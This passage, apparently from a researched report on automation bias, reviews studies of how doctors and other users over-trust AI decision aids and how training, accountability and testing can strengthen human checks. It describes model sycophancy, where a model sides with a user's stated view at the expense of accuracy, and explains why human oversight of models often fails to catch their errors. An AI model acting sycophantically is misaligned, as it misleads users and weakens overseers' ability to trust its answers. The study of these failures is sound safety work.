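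Everything in the replies is true, but a blood clot in the lung also causes pain on breathing in, and tenderness does not rule one out. The swollen calf never came up because it had nothing to do with a strained muscle, yet it is a possible sign of a clot in the leg that could travel to the lung. The doctor now has two replies and a physical sign in favour of her diagnosis, although she asked no question whose answer could have counted against it.

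| | Leading conversation | Neutral conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Facts supplied | Chest pain, a week of coughing | All findings, including the swollen calf, and no suspected diagnosis |
| Opening question | "Could this be a strained chest muscle?" | "What could cause this, and which dangerous causes should I rule out?" |
| Follow-up | "What else would support that?" | "Which findings would tell these causes apart?" |

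The neutral follow-up asks how well each finding fits the alternatives as well as the favourite, which is what the likelihood ratio measures.

The doctor caused much of the trouble by not mentioning the calf and asking only for support for her view. Even a very accurate model could have given her the same replies. A model makes things worse if it also plays down evidence that she did supply. This is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to side with what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. A neutral question should help with both problems because it includes the missing facts and gives the model no opinion to side with.

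### How sure the model sounds

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers. Researchers can often read these probabilities, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) examined how much of this information reaches the reader. Online participants saw questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers then calculated how often the correct answer had the higher score when paired with a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

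| | Model's internal probability | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 78% | 59% |

The models' internal probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful, but very little of it appeared in the text. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better than other participants at judging the multiple-choice answers.

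Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, but the study's design probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50 to 63% of them. Someone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have been too confident on these questions. The choice of questions does not explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

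In a second experiment with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Readers had the most confidence in long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, less in short ones of 24 to 34 words, and the least in a single sentence with no reasons. The extra text did not help them separate right answers from wrong ones. Readers were also more confident when the explanation began with "I am sure" than when it began with "I am not sure", although the researchers assigned these phrases without regard to the model's internal probability.

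Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible. Developers train models to give answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed ones. Once a model has given an answer, it may also produce whatever text best fits that answer. The experiments did not test either explanation.

The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal probability, by keeping only the trials in which the two corresponded. Readers' estimates came closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at spotting doubtful answers. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.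 Honest wording should help a doctor more, because a doctor can respond to "I am not sure" by ordering a test.

### What a model's agreement is worth

If people prefer answers that agree with them, training on their preferences could produce sycophancy in the same way that it could produce long explanations. Sycophancy may partly explain why the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial repeated so many of the physicians' own diagnoses, but some of the overlap may be legitimate because physicians' suggestions are often good.

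A model's agreement is evidence only to the extent that the model would have disagreed if the user had been wrong. Take again a person who is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and an aid that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Now suppose that the aid sometimes gives in and sides with the person when it would otherwise have disagreed:

| How often the aid gives in | It agrees when the person is right | It agrees when the person is wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
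|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 90% | 10% | 97% |
| Half the time | 95% | 55% | 87% |
| Always | 100% | 100% | 80% |

In the last row, the person has learned nothing from consulting the aid. A single reply looks the same in all three rows, so a user who assumes the aid agreed independently will be 97% sure in each case.

People become more confident when an AI agrees with them. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave 81 laypeople short descriptions of patients and asked them to choose one of three diagnoses and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. A recorded voice then recommended a diagnosis, and participants answered again. The researchers scripted the voice to agree with each participant on four cases and contradict them on the other four.

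| Average per answer | AI agreed | AI contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Confidence before and after | 4.46 → 5.42 | 4.42 → 4.34 |
| Time to the final decision | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues argue that unbiased people would have lost about as much confidence after contradiction as they gained after agreement, but this is doubtful because nearly half of the participants switched diagnoses, so their second confidence rating was for a different diagnosis. Suppose someone is 60% sure of one diagnosis and gives the other two 20% each, and an AI that is right 80% of the time recommends one of the others. If the AI's errors fall evenly on the wrong options, the person should switch and be about 67% sure of the new diagnosis, slightly more than before. The participants who switched were slightly more confident,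 by 0.24 points. Those who kept their diagnosis lost only 0.36 points, which looks more like confirmation bias, although they may have had the best reasons to distrust the AI.

The study's tasks had no correct answers, so it can't show how much of the added confidence was false. The AI's agreement was also scripted, so the study measured how people respond to agreement rather than how often real models agree when they shouldn't. A sycophantic model would raise the confidence of users who are wrong by just as much, and the short decision times suggest they would seldom stop to reconsider.

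Half of the recommendations came in a warm, human-like voice with breaths and hesitations, and half in a flat, synthetic one. Participants rated the human-like voice as more trustworthy, but it had no measurable effect on their diagnoses or confidence. Giving a hospital chatbot a mechanical voice to keep patients sceptical would probably have little effect.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), two Wharton School researchers, use the term *cognitive surrender* in their preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. They contrast it with giving a tool a defined task, such as using a calculator to do a sum. They build a theory around this idea in which AI is a third system of thought, alongside fast intuition and slow reasoning. The behaviour they measured is close to what Mosier and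 Skitka called automation bias 30 years earlier, and the results are informative whether or not the theory holds.

Participants worked on seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it answer some puzzles correctly and give the tempting wrong answer, with a short rationale, to others.

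| Puzzles solved | Without AI | AI available and right | AI available and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, 359 people | 46% | 71% | 32% |
| Second study, frequent users, no time limit | 47% | 80% | 20% |
| Second study, frequent users, 30 seconds per puzzle | 33% | 71% | 12% |

In the second study, the figures without AI come from one puzzle that every participant solved alone. Frequent users are those who chose to open the chatbot at least twice, and they may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with. The first study is better evidence because the researchers randomly chose which participants had the chatbot.

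People in the first study who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 80% of the time. This figure overstates the harm, because the chatbot gave the wrong answer that people tend to think of themselves, and unaided participants got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 46% to 32% is a better measure. Participants gave only a final answer, so the study can't distinguish those who abandoned correct reasoning from those who had already made the mistake and saw the chatbot confirm it.

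The first study also shows how AI affects people's estimates of their own performance. Participants with the chatbot rated their overall confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it. If half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, participants who had it solved about 51% of the puzzles. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 points for the unaided group. These gaps are approximate because a general confidence rating is not quite an estimate of one's score. But confidence was 12 points higher with the chatbot, while accuracy was about five points higher, and people who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

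Participants who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often. In a third study, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid for correct answers and told participants after each puzzle whether they were right. They report that these measures improved performance, but wrong AI answers still lowered it.

### Research that confirms the model's answer

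Checking a model's answer online, which puzzle solvers can't do, doesn't necessarily help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, hired 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 difficult two-choice questions each, on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The freelancers knew that the model was usually but not always right; it was right on 75% of the questions. For each question, they read the model's answer and argument, then spent about 20 minutes researching online.

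Participants' research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. The same happened in a later group who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. If an argument contains five true statements and one false one, a person who verifies the five true ones will feel that the research has gone well.

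The freelancers were right on about 74% of the questions. Ten others, who did the same research without seeing the model's answer, were right on 73%. The comparison is rough because the second group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Still, there is little sign that seeing the model's answer, which was right three times in four, improved on a careful search. Half of the 106 freelancers also received a list of research questions that the model had written for testing its own answer. The list did not help, and experts judged only about 40% of its questions likely to be useful.

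In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 192 online participants answered four questions each, alone and then again after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read a model-written argument for each of the two possible answers. Final accuracy was 73% in this group and 69% in the other, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit. Neither group did better than the model, which answered 75% of the questions correctly.

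Reading both arguments made people less ready to adopt the model's answer. On average, someone who began at 50% confidence in that answer would have ended at about 74% after reading both arguments, and at about 83% without them. People who read both were also more accurate when the model was wrong, and not clearly less accurate when it was right. In some other experiments, by contrast, well-written objections led some people to abandon correct answers. The accuracy result comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

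### A copilot that listens to the consultation

The doctor with the chest-pain patient had to decide what to type, but a newer kind of aid listens to the consultation and displays possible diagnoses while the doctor and patient talk. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested one with 13 family physicians in Madrid, who held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the copilot and supplied the licence for the study. The data and analysis code are public, which makes this tie less of a problem, but an independent group should repeat the trial.

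The researchers randomized whether the physician saw the copilot's suggestions in each consultation. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in an estimated 75% of consultations with the copilot and 62% without it (95% interval for the difference 3 to 23 points). Their first choice was correct in 57% with the copilot and 48% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The copilot would probably help less in an ordinary practice, because the researchers had picked difficult cases and barred physicians from using reference works or the internet.

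In the trial, the copilot also ran in the background of the consultations where physicians couldn't see it, which provided a comparison that most experiments on wrong advice lack. When its leading suggestion was wrong and visible, physicians put the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When it was wrong and hidden, they did so in 19 of 47 (40%). Without the second figure, all 29 would look like automation bias. The estimated difference is 17 percentage points, with an interval from −3 to 37, so the trial doesn't establish overreliance but can't rule out a large amount of it.

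The 40% is worrying in its own right, because it means the physicians and the copilot often made the same mistake independently of the display. Difficult cases can mislead both. The copilot also had only the information that came up in the conversation, which the physician steered. A physician who suspects a strained muscle will ask about coughing and lifting, so the copilot will have mostly evidence about muscles. The trial didn't test this explanation, but if it is correct, a user's hypothesis can shape a model's answer even if the user never states it.

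In an exploratory analysis, the copilot raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 on the easiest quarter. Part of this pattern is probably due to chance, because the researchers ranked cases by how well physicians had done without the copilot. If physicians happened to do well on a case, it counted as easy and left little room for the copilot to improve accuracy.

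### Which remedies have evidence

| Remedy | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that matches the model's confidence | Simulated by Steyvers and colleagues | Readers judged the answers better but did not answer better themselves |
| Arguments for both sides | Tested by Recchia and colleagues | No clear overall gain, but fewer mistakes when the model was wrong |
| Research questions from the same model | Tested by Recchia and colleagues | No gain |
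| Payment and immediate feedback | Tested together by Shaw and Nave | Wrong answers still did harm |
| Machine-like voice | Tested by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | No measurable difference |
| Second model | Tested by Qazi and colleagues together with an accuracy figure | Better diagnostic reasoning, but the cause is unclear |
| Neutral questions | No comparison with leading questions in these experiments | Unknown |
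| Prompts to consider alternatives, flags for missing evidence | Proposed by Cusacovich and colleagues | Unknown |

The evidence for using a second model to check the first is mixed. Recchia and colleagues also built an automatic checker, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke an answer into separate facts, a search tool looked for support for each, and Claude gave a verdict. The checker was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly. A second model is also of little use if the user tells it what the first one concluded, because it may then agree with that conclusion.

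Asking neutral questions has the weakest direct evidence, but the argument for it is strong and it takes almost no effort. Recchia and colleagues advised all of their online participants to ask the model about each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question, starting a new conversation each time. Because everyone received this advice, the experiment can't show whether it worked. A doctor could use the same method to check for sycophancy by describing the patient with her own diagnosis in one conversation and with a rival diagnosis in another. If the model endorses both, its agreement is very little evidence that her diagnosis is right.

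The experiment with arguments for both sides gives some support for asking a language model for the opposing argument, but its participants received that argument automatically. A doctor who already feels sure is unlikely to ask for one, so a hospital that wants this protection should have the software supply it.

### When errors become rarer

These experiments used models released by 2024, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on many tasks. This helps patients directly, but it may also make each remaining mistake harder to catch. If a model is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases and doctors catch 40% of the errors, 120 get through. If its successor is wrong in only 20 of 1,000, at most 20 errors can get through, even if the doctors stop checking.

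The successor can do worse where the human check used to work well. If the old model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 95 of those errors, five get through. A new model that is wrong in 30 cases will let more than five through unless reviewers catch at least 25 of them. In general, a new model reduces the number of uncaught errors only if

*e*₂ × (1 − *c*₂) < *e*₁ × (1 − *c*₁),

where *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that people catch, and 1 and 2 stand for the old and the new model. More harmful errors should again count for more on both sides.

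People may catch a smaller share of models' errors as models become more consistent and learn more. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people had reached the right answer although the model's own answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the person had drawn contradictions out of the model, pieced the answer together by questioning it from several angles, or both. A more consistent model gives people fewer contradictions to find. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They concluded that the people had probably contributed facts that the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

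For most users who check poorly, the more accurate model is still the better choice. But an organisation can't assume that its staff will catch the remaining errors, particularly if they learn about the case mainly from the model. It needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone having doubts. For the man with chest pain, a rule could require a clot test whenever a patient has a swollen calf, whatever diagnosis the doctor and the model agree on.

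## Training, practice and working conditions

Few decisions can be governed by a fixed rule, such as testing every swollen calf for a clot, so organisations try to get people to doubt at the right moments, usually through a course. They use the word "training" for any of four measures: telling people about automation bias, letting them experience the decision aid's failures, keeping them in practice without it, and holding them accountable for their accuracy. These measures affect different errors, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

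### Telling people about the bias

Skitka's report to NASA describes a second experiment with the flight simulation, in which all 144 students had the aid. The aid again gave no notice of six events and gave a wrong directive on six others. The researchers told some students they could check its directives against the gauges and the map, and told others they must. A third group also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them.

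| Instruction | Average commission errors out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, with an explanation of both errors | 2.59 |

Explaining the errors cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instruction. Ordering students to check made no reliable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every directive, which the researchers did for half the students.

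None of the instructions affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This may be because a wrong directive can remind a student of the lesson, while an event that the aid misses gives no reminder. The students flew soon after their instruction, so the experiment did not test how long the lesson's effects last. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That fits these results if "prevent" means "eliminate", because even the best-instructed group followed 43% of the wrong directives.

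A warning can also increase checking without improving decisions. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters. Participants chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. For each job, the researchers had deliberately made the dashboard overrate two applicants who did not meet an essential requirement and underrate one whose academic title it did not recognise.

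| Average per participant | Basic instructions | Warned about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 |
| Own rating of the decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 |

Chance could explain the small differences in which applicants the groups chose, but the warned participants rated their decisions significantly higher. This looks like false confidence, though two of the four rating questions were about how thoroughly participants had checked, and the warned group had checked more. The basic instructions left little room for improvement, since participants who received them already chose, on average, more than four of the five suitable applicants. The paper's abstract recommends informing users about errors to improve decisions, which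 goes further than these results support.

Participants who opened more pages chose more suitable applicants, but this may be because careful people both check more and choose better. A warning led participants to check more but did not clearly improve their choices. An employer who judges a training course by how much more staff check afterwards may therefore overrate it.

General courses on AI have not prevented errors either. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, physicians were still vulnerable to planted errors after 20 hours of AI training. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate.

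Both groups rated the AI's influence higher than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. They apparently noticed that it had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Every student heard the lecture, so the exercise can't show whether the lecture helped. Some of the 65 might also have improved simply by thinking about the case again. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such lectures with practice cases and teacher-led discussion. Teachers could then point out which changes were mistakes, since students seemed unable to judge this for themselves.

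Training users does not change the design of the system they use. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for what users must understand about a system. It also notes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among pilots, who are highly trained.

### Letting people experience the aid's failures

People might take a failure more seriously if it has happened to them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and a graph of recent readings.

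All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, half of them worked through ten faults, two of which the aid missed, and the experimenter told them after each session which faults they had overlooked. For the other half, the aid reported all ten. All the students then ran the system for 100 minutes. The aid reported the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

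| Share of students who made the error | Only heard about failures | Also experienced misses |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

This effect on omission errors is much larger than that of any instruction in the flight simulation, but the groups were so small that one student changes a percentage by about ten points. The students who had only heard about failures caught up with the others after the aid's first miss. In a real plant or hospital, though, they would have missed a fault before learning what the others had learned in training.

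Training in which the aid missed faults did not protect students against the wrong diagnosis. These students looked at more readings while the aid reported nothing, but did not check its diagnoses more thoroughly. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which the aid instead gave false diagnoses during training. Those students checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard about failures, but checked no more often when the aid reported no fault.

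Distrust therefore did not spread from one function of the aid to the other. This helps, because a person who has seen the alarm fail does not start rejecting every diagnosis, but it also means training has to include each kind of failure. A radiologist who has practised only on tumours that the aid missed may still order a biopsy when the aid flags healthy tissue.

More checking would not have prevented every mistake. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings during earlier faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it. But about a fifth of those who followed it did so right after looking at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. They may have looked without taking the readings in, or trusted the aid more than the readings. A trainer could ask people to state what a reading shows before they act on it, but the experiment did not test this.

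The students took the test on the same day they trained with the aid, so their results are not evidence that an employee who sees two failures in training will still be watching for them five months later.

### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge worried that operators lose skills they no longer use. In medicine, the most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used such an AI performed without it.

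The ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists* describes a study at four Polish centres, which introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned examinations to go ahead with or without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations without AI | Before the centres introduced AI | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Patients examined | 795 | 648 |
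| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

The fall of six percentage points means doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* reports a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though its true size could be small.

The study does not establish that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison centres that carried on without AI. Other changes over that winter, such as busier clinics or different patients, could have contributed. Differences in patients' age and sex don't seem to be responsible. The raw figures imply that the odds of finding an adenoma afterwards were 0.73 times what they had been, and the researchers' estimate after adjusting for age and sex was similar, at 0.69. But patients may have differed in other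 ways, such as the reason for their examination.

According to The Hospitalist, detection fell in all four centres but by very different amounts, which suggests that local conditions mattered. The doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight afterwards, too few to show whether the change harmed anyone. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) commented on the study in a letter to the same journal, but the findings still need testing in a trial with comparison centres.

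"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word. The study ended in March 2022, about three months after the AI was introduced, and a doctor who has done 2,000 colonoscopies probably doesn't forget what an adenoma looks like in that time. The doctors might instead have searched less actively because they had become used to waiting for a mark on the screen. The detection rates fit both explanations. Doctors who had lost the skill would need practice, while those who were just searching less actively could recover quickly once they knew they were working without the AI.

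Longer use may also weaken people's ability to catch the aid's errors. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his research on different forms of AI assistance. Systems that gave direct answers, rather than helping people think, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how large the problem is, but it does give a reason to distrust a trial that lasts only a week, even if it shows efficiency gains.

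Reg ​ular work without the aid gives people practice, but it can harm patients if the aid is good. Suppose radiologists find 80% of cancers with an aid and 74% without it, close to the rates in the Swedish screening trial. If they read 5% of films unaided for practice, about 50 of every 1,000 cancers will be on those films, and they will miss about three more than they would with the aid. Practising on old films with known answers avoids this harm and lets radiologists see how well they did, although they may try harder than usual because they know it is practice.

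A radiologist who records her own reading before she sees the aid's answer practises on every film at no extra risk to patients. A doctor using a live colonoscopy aid cannot do this, because the marks appear while the camera moves. None of these studies tested whether either practice prevents a fall in performance.

### Making people answerable

Employers often state in their policies that the human remains responsible. Kupfer and colleagues tested this kind of statement by telling a third group of participants that European data-protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. This group reported feeling more responsible than the group with basic instructions (3.50 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). But they did not check significantly more, and they did not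 choose more suitable applicants.

Other experiments found that accountability helped. In one published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants responsible for their overall performance, and those participants checked the aid more and made better decisions. Kupfer and colleagues had expected a benefit because of this result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable.

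Mosier and colleagues found that making professional pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable regardless did check more, but this is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Perhaps an experimenter's demand adds little for people already responsible for their passengers' lives, but gives students a reason to care.

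The wording of accountability instructions may matter too. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made people responsible for how well they performed, while Kupfer and colleagues cited a legal duty and told participants they would be asked for their reasons. A recruiter can satisfy that duty by preparing a good explanation for following the dashboard. The experiments did not compare the two forms of accountability directly, so this is a guess, but it favours telling reviewers that someone will check whether their decisions were correct.

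An organisation also has to look at what it already holds reviewers accountable for. If managers count cases per hour, the reviewer is accountable for speed, whatever the policy says. If they investigate her only when she overrules the aid and turns out to be wrong, agreeing is safer for her. They should examine wrong agreements as well as wrong objections, and judge her over enough cases that one unlucky decision doesn't decide the result. She also needs enough time to do the checks she is accountable for.

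### Adding a second person

Many organisations put two people on a dangerous task and expect the second to catch what the first misses. The flight experiment with 144 students tested this. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the gauges and the map. The pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot also did multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

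The second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. The students missed an average of 31% of the events that the aid did not flag. If each member of a pair had watched as closely as a student flying alone, and their lapses had been unrelated, a pair would have missed only about 10%. The experiment was large enough to show a gain of that size, though it could have missed a small one. Skitka's *Automation bias and errors* (2000) is the journal version of this work.

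A parallel study at a NASA research centre found that automation bias also persisted in two-person crews of professional pilots. The study did not include pilots flying alone, so it does not show whether they would have made more of these errors.

Pairs may fail because each member relies on the other as well as on the aid. Psychologists call this social loafing. Skitka's report cites an experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. The co-pilot also saw the same announcements as the pilot, so the aid's silence could mislead them both.

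Independent readings like those in Berger and colleagues' datasets avoid both problems, so the gains there don't contradict this failure. A hospital that pays for two people should have them work separately before they compare answers, because two radiologists sitting at the same screen while the aid displays "no finding" may provide little more than one check.

### Attention, workload and shifts

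Even well-trained and conscientious people lose attention under some conditions. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

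After about 20 minutes, people whose system performed at a constant level were substantially worse at detecting the malfunctions it missed than people whose system's performance varied. Constancy mattered as well as the level of performance, since the constant group included people whose system always performed poorly. Changes in performance probably give users repeated reasons to check the system, whereas people with a constant system can settle into a fixed habit of checking and stop reconsidering that habit.

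This is a problem for anyone buying an aid, because consistent performance is usually desirable. Making an aid worse every ten minutes would harm patients and, as Bainbridge warned, undermine trust in it. A hospital could instead vary the radiologist's work, for example by alternating aided reading with practice films, although the simulator experiment doesn't show that this would work.

Parasuraman and colleagues also removed the steering and fuel tasks. With only the malfunctions to watch for, people detected the system's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. This is the best evidence here for giving a reviewer one task at a time. But the sessions were short, and other researchers have found automation bias in people with a single task, so removing other tasks will not fully prevent it.

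Interruptions bring back competing tasks. Suppose a radiologist has to read 15 films an hour, which allows four minutes for each, and also takes five phone calls an hour. If each call lasts two minutes and she needs another minute to find her place, she loses 15 minutes and has three minutes per film. She still has to report on every film, so she is likely to skip steps that seem optional, such as opening last year's film when the aid has already displayed "no finding". The hospital could have someone else take the calls for an hour at a time, and she could restart an interrupted film from the beginning.

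Time pressure can make people rely more on the aid even without interruptions, as it did in the pathology experiment with a countdown. Spatola argues that productivity targets and scarce time make acceptance routine, because questioning the system seems to take more effort than it is worth. Reducing the workload is therefore a safety measure, and telling staff to be vigilant is not a substitute for it.

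None of these experiments compared shift lengths, night work or break schedules, so the 20 minutes in the simulator experiment are not a recommended interval between breaks. But testers in Anthropic's permission study refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests than at the start, which also favours short blocks of checking. A hospital could alternate such blocks with other work, schedule the most dangerous cases early, and hand unfinished cases to the next shift instead of speeding up at the end of the day. It can then check its own records to see whether people catch fewer errors late in a block, and adjust the block length.

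### A programme for a hospital

The hospital with the X-ray aid could combine these measures as follows. "Tested" means that an experiment, not necessarily in a hospital, compared people with and without the measure.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Explain omission and commission errors, with examples from this aid | Tested | Fewer commission errors among students, no change in omission errors |
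| Have staff read films on which the aid misses tumours | Tested in process control | Far fewer students overlooked the first missed fault |
| Include films on which the aid flags healthy tissue | Tested for checking | Trainees checked false diagnoses more thoroughly |
| Tell each person which wrong advice they followed and which right advice they rejected | Inferred | Hayden and colleagues recommend a discussion after practice |
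| Repeat the practice every few months | Inferred | The experiments tested people soon after training |
| Practise on old films without the aid | Inferred | Detection fell in the colonoscopy study, but nobody tested a remedy |
| Hold staff answerable for accuracy over many cases | Tested, with mixed results | Helped students in two experiments, with no clear effect on pilots or in the recruitment task |
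| Have second readers work separately | Simulated from existing judgments | Pairs who watched the same aid together did no better than individuals |
| Keep other tasks away during checking | Tested in a simulator | People detected failures efficiently when they had nothing else to do |
| Limit the length of each block and the number of films | Inferred | Attention fell within sessions, but nobody compared schedules |

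If the hospital has only a morning for training, it should spend most of that time on films where the aid fails. Explaining the two errors takes a few minutes, and a reminder to be careful probably adds little. The failures should come from the aid the staff will use, because staff who train on invented failures may learn to look for mistakes the aid never makes.

Training films need to include far more errors by the aid than ordinary work does, so the trainer should tell staff the aid's real error rate on the hospital's own patients. Otherwise, a radiologist who has just watched the aid fail on two films in ten might expect the same the next day and reject good advice, even if the aid fails on only two in a hundred in ordinary work. Later practice can use the same kind of film, but the hospital should keep a separate set of seeded errors for testing, so that staff can't do well just by remembering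 the answers.

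## Testing the human check before and during service

A hospital that has trained its radiologists still doesn't know how many of the aid's mistakes they will catch. To find out, it can give them films whose correct readings it knows, attach wrong advice to some, and compare their answers with and without the aid. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, likewise treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct evaluation. The hospital should run the test before the aid enters service and continue a smaller version afterwards, because both the aid and its users change.

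### Collecting the answers

The hospital needs two answers from each radiologist on each film, one without the aid and one with it. It can collect both in one sitting by having her record a reading, see the aid's output and then revise. Most of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* worked this way.

A hospital can run the test in one sitting if its radiologists will also give their own answers before seeing the aid's output in ordinary work. If they will see the output first, the hospital should test that order and collect the unaided answers in a separate session. Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks between sessions so that the pathology experts would forget the images. But all the experts worked without the AI first, so practice may have helped them in the second session. A hospital can avoid this problem by having half its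 radiologists start with the aid. It should also have some of them read the same films twice without the aid, because people change their answers even without advice.

The test participants should be the people who will do the work. In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were laypeople or online workers, so published rates are a poor substitute for a local test.

Radiologists should also give their confidence as a percentage with every answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display for people who check the work of AI agents. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident with the display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. A hospital that measured only speed and satisfaction would have judged the display a success.

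### Making seeded errors realistic

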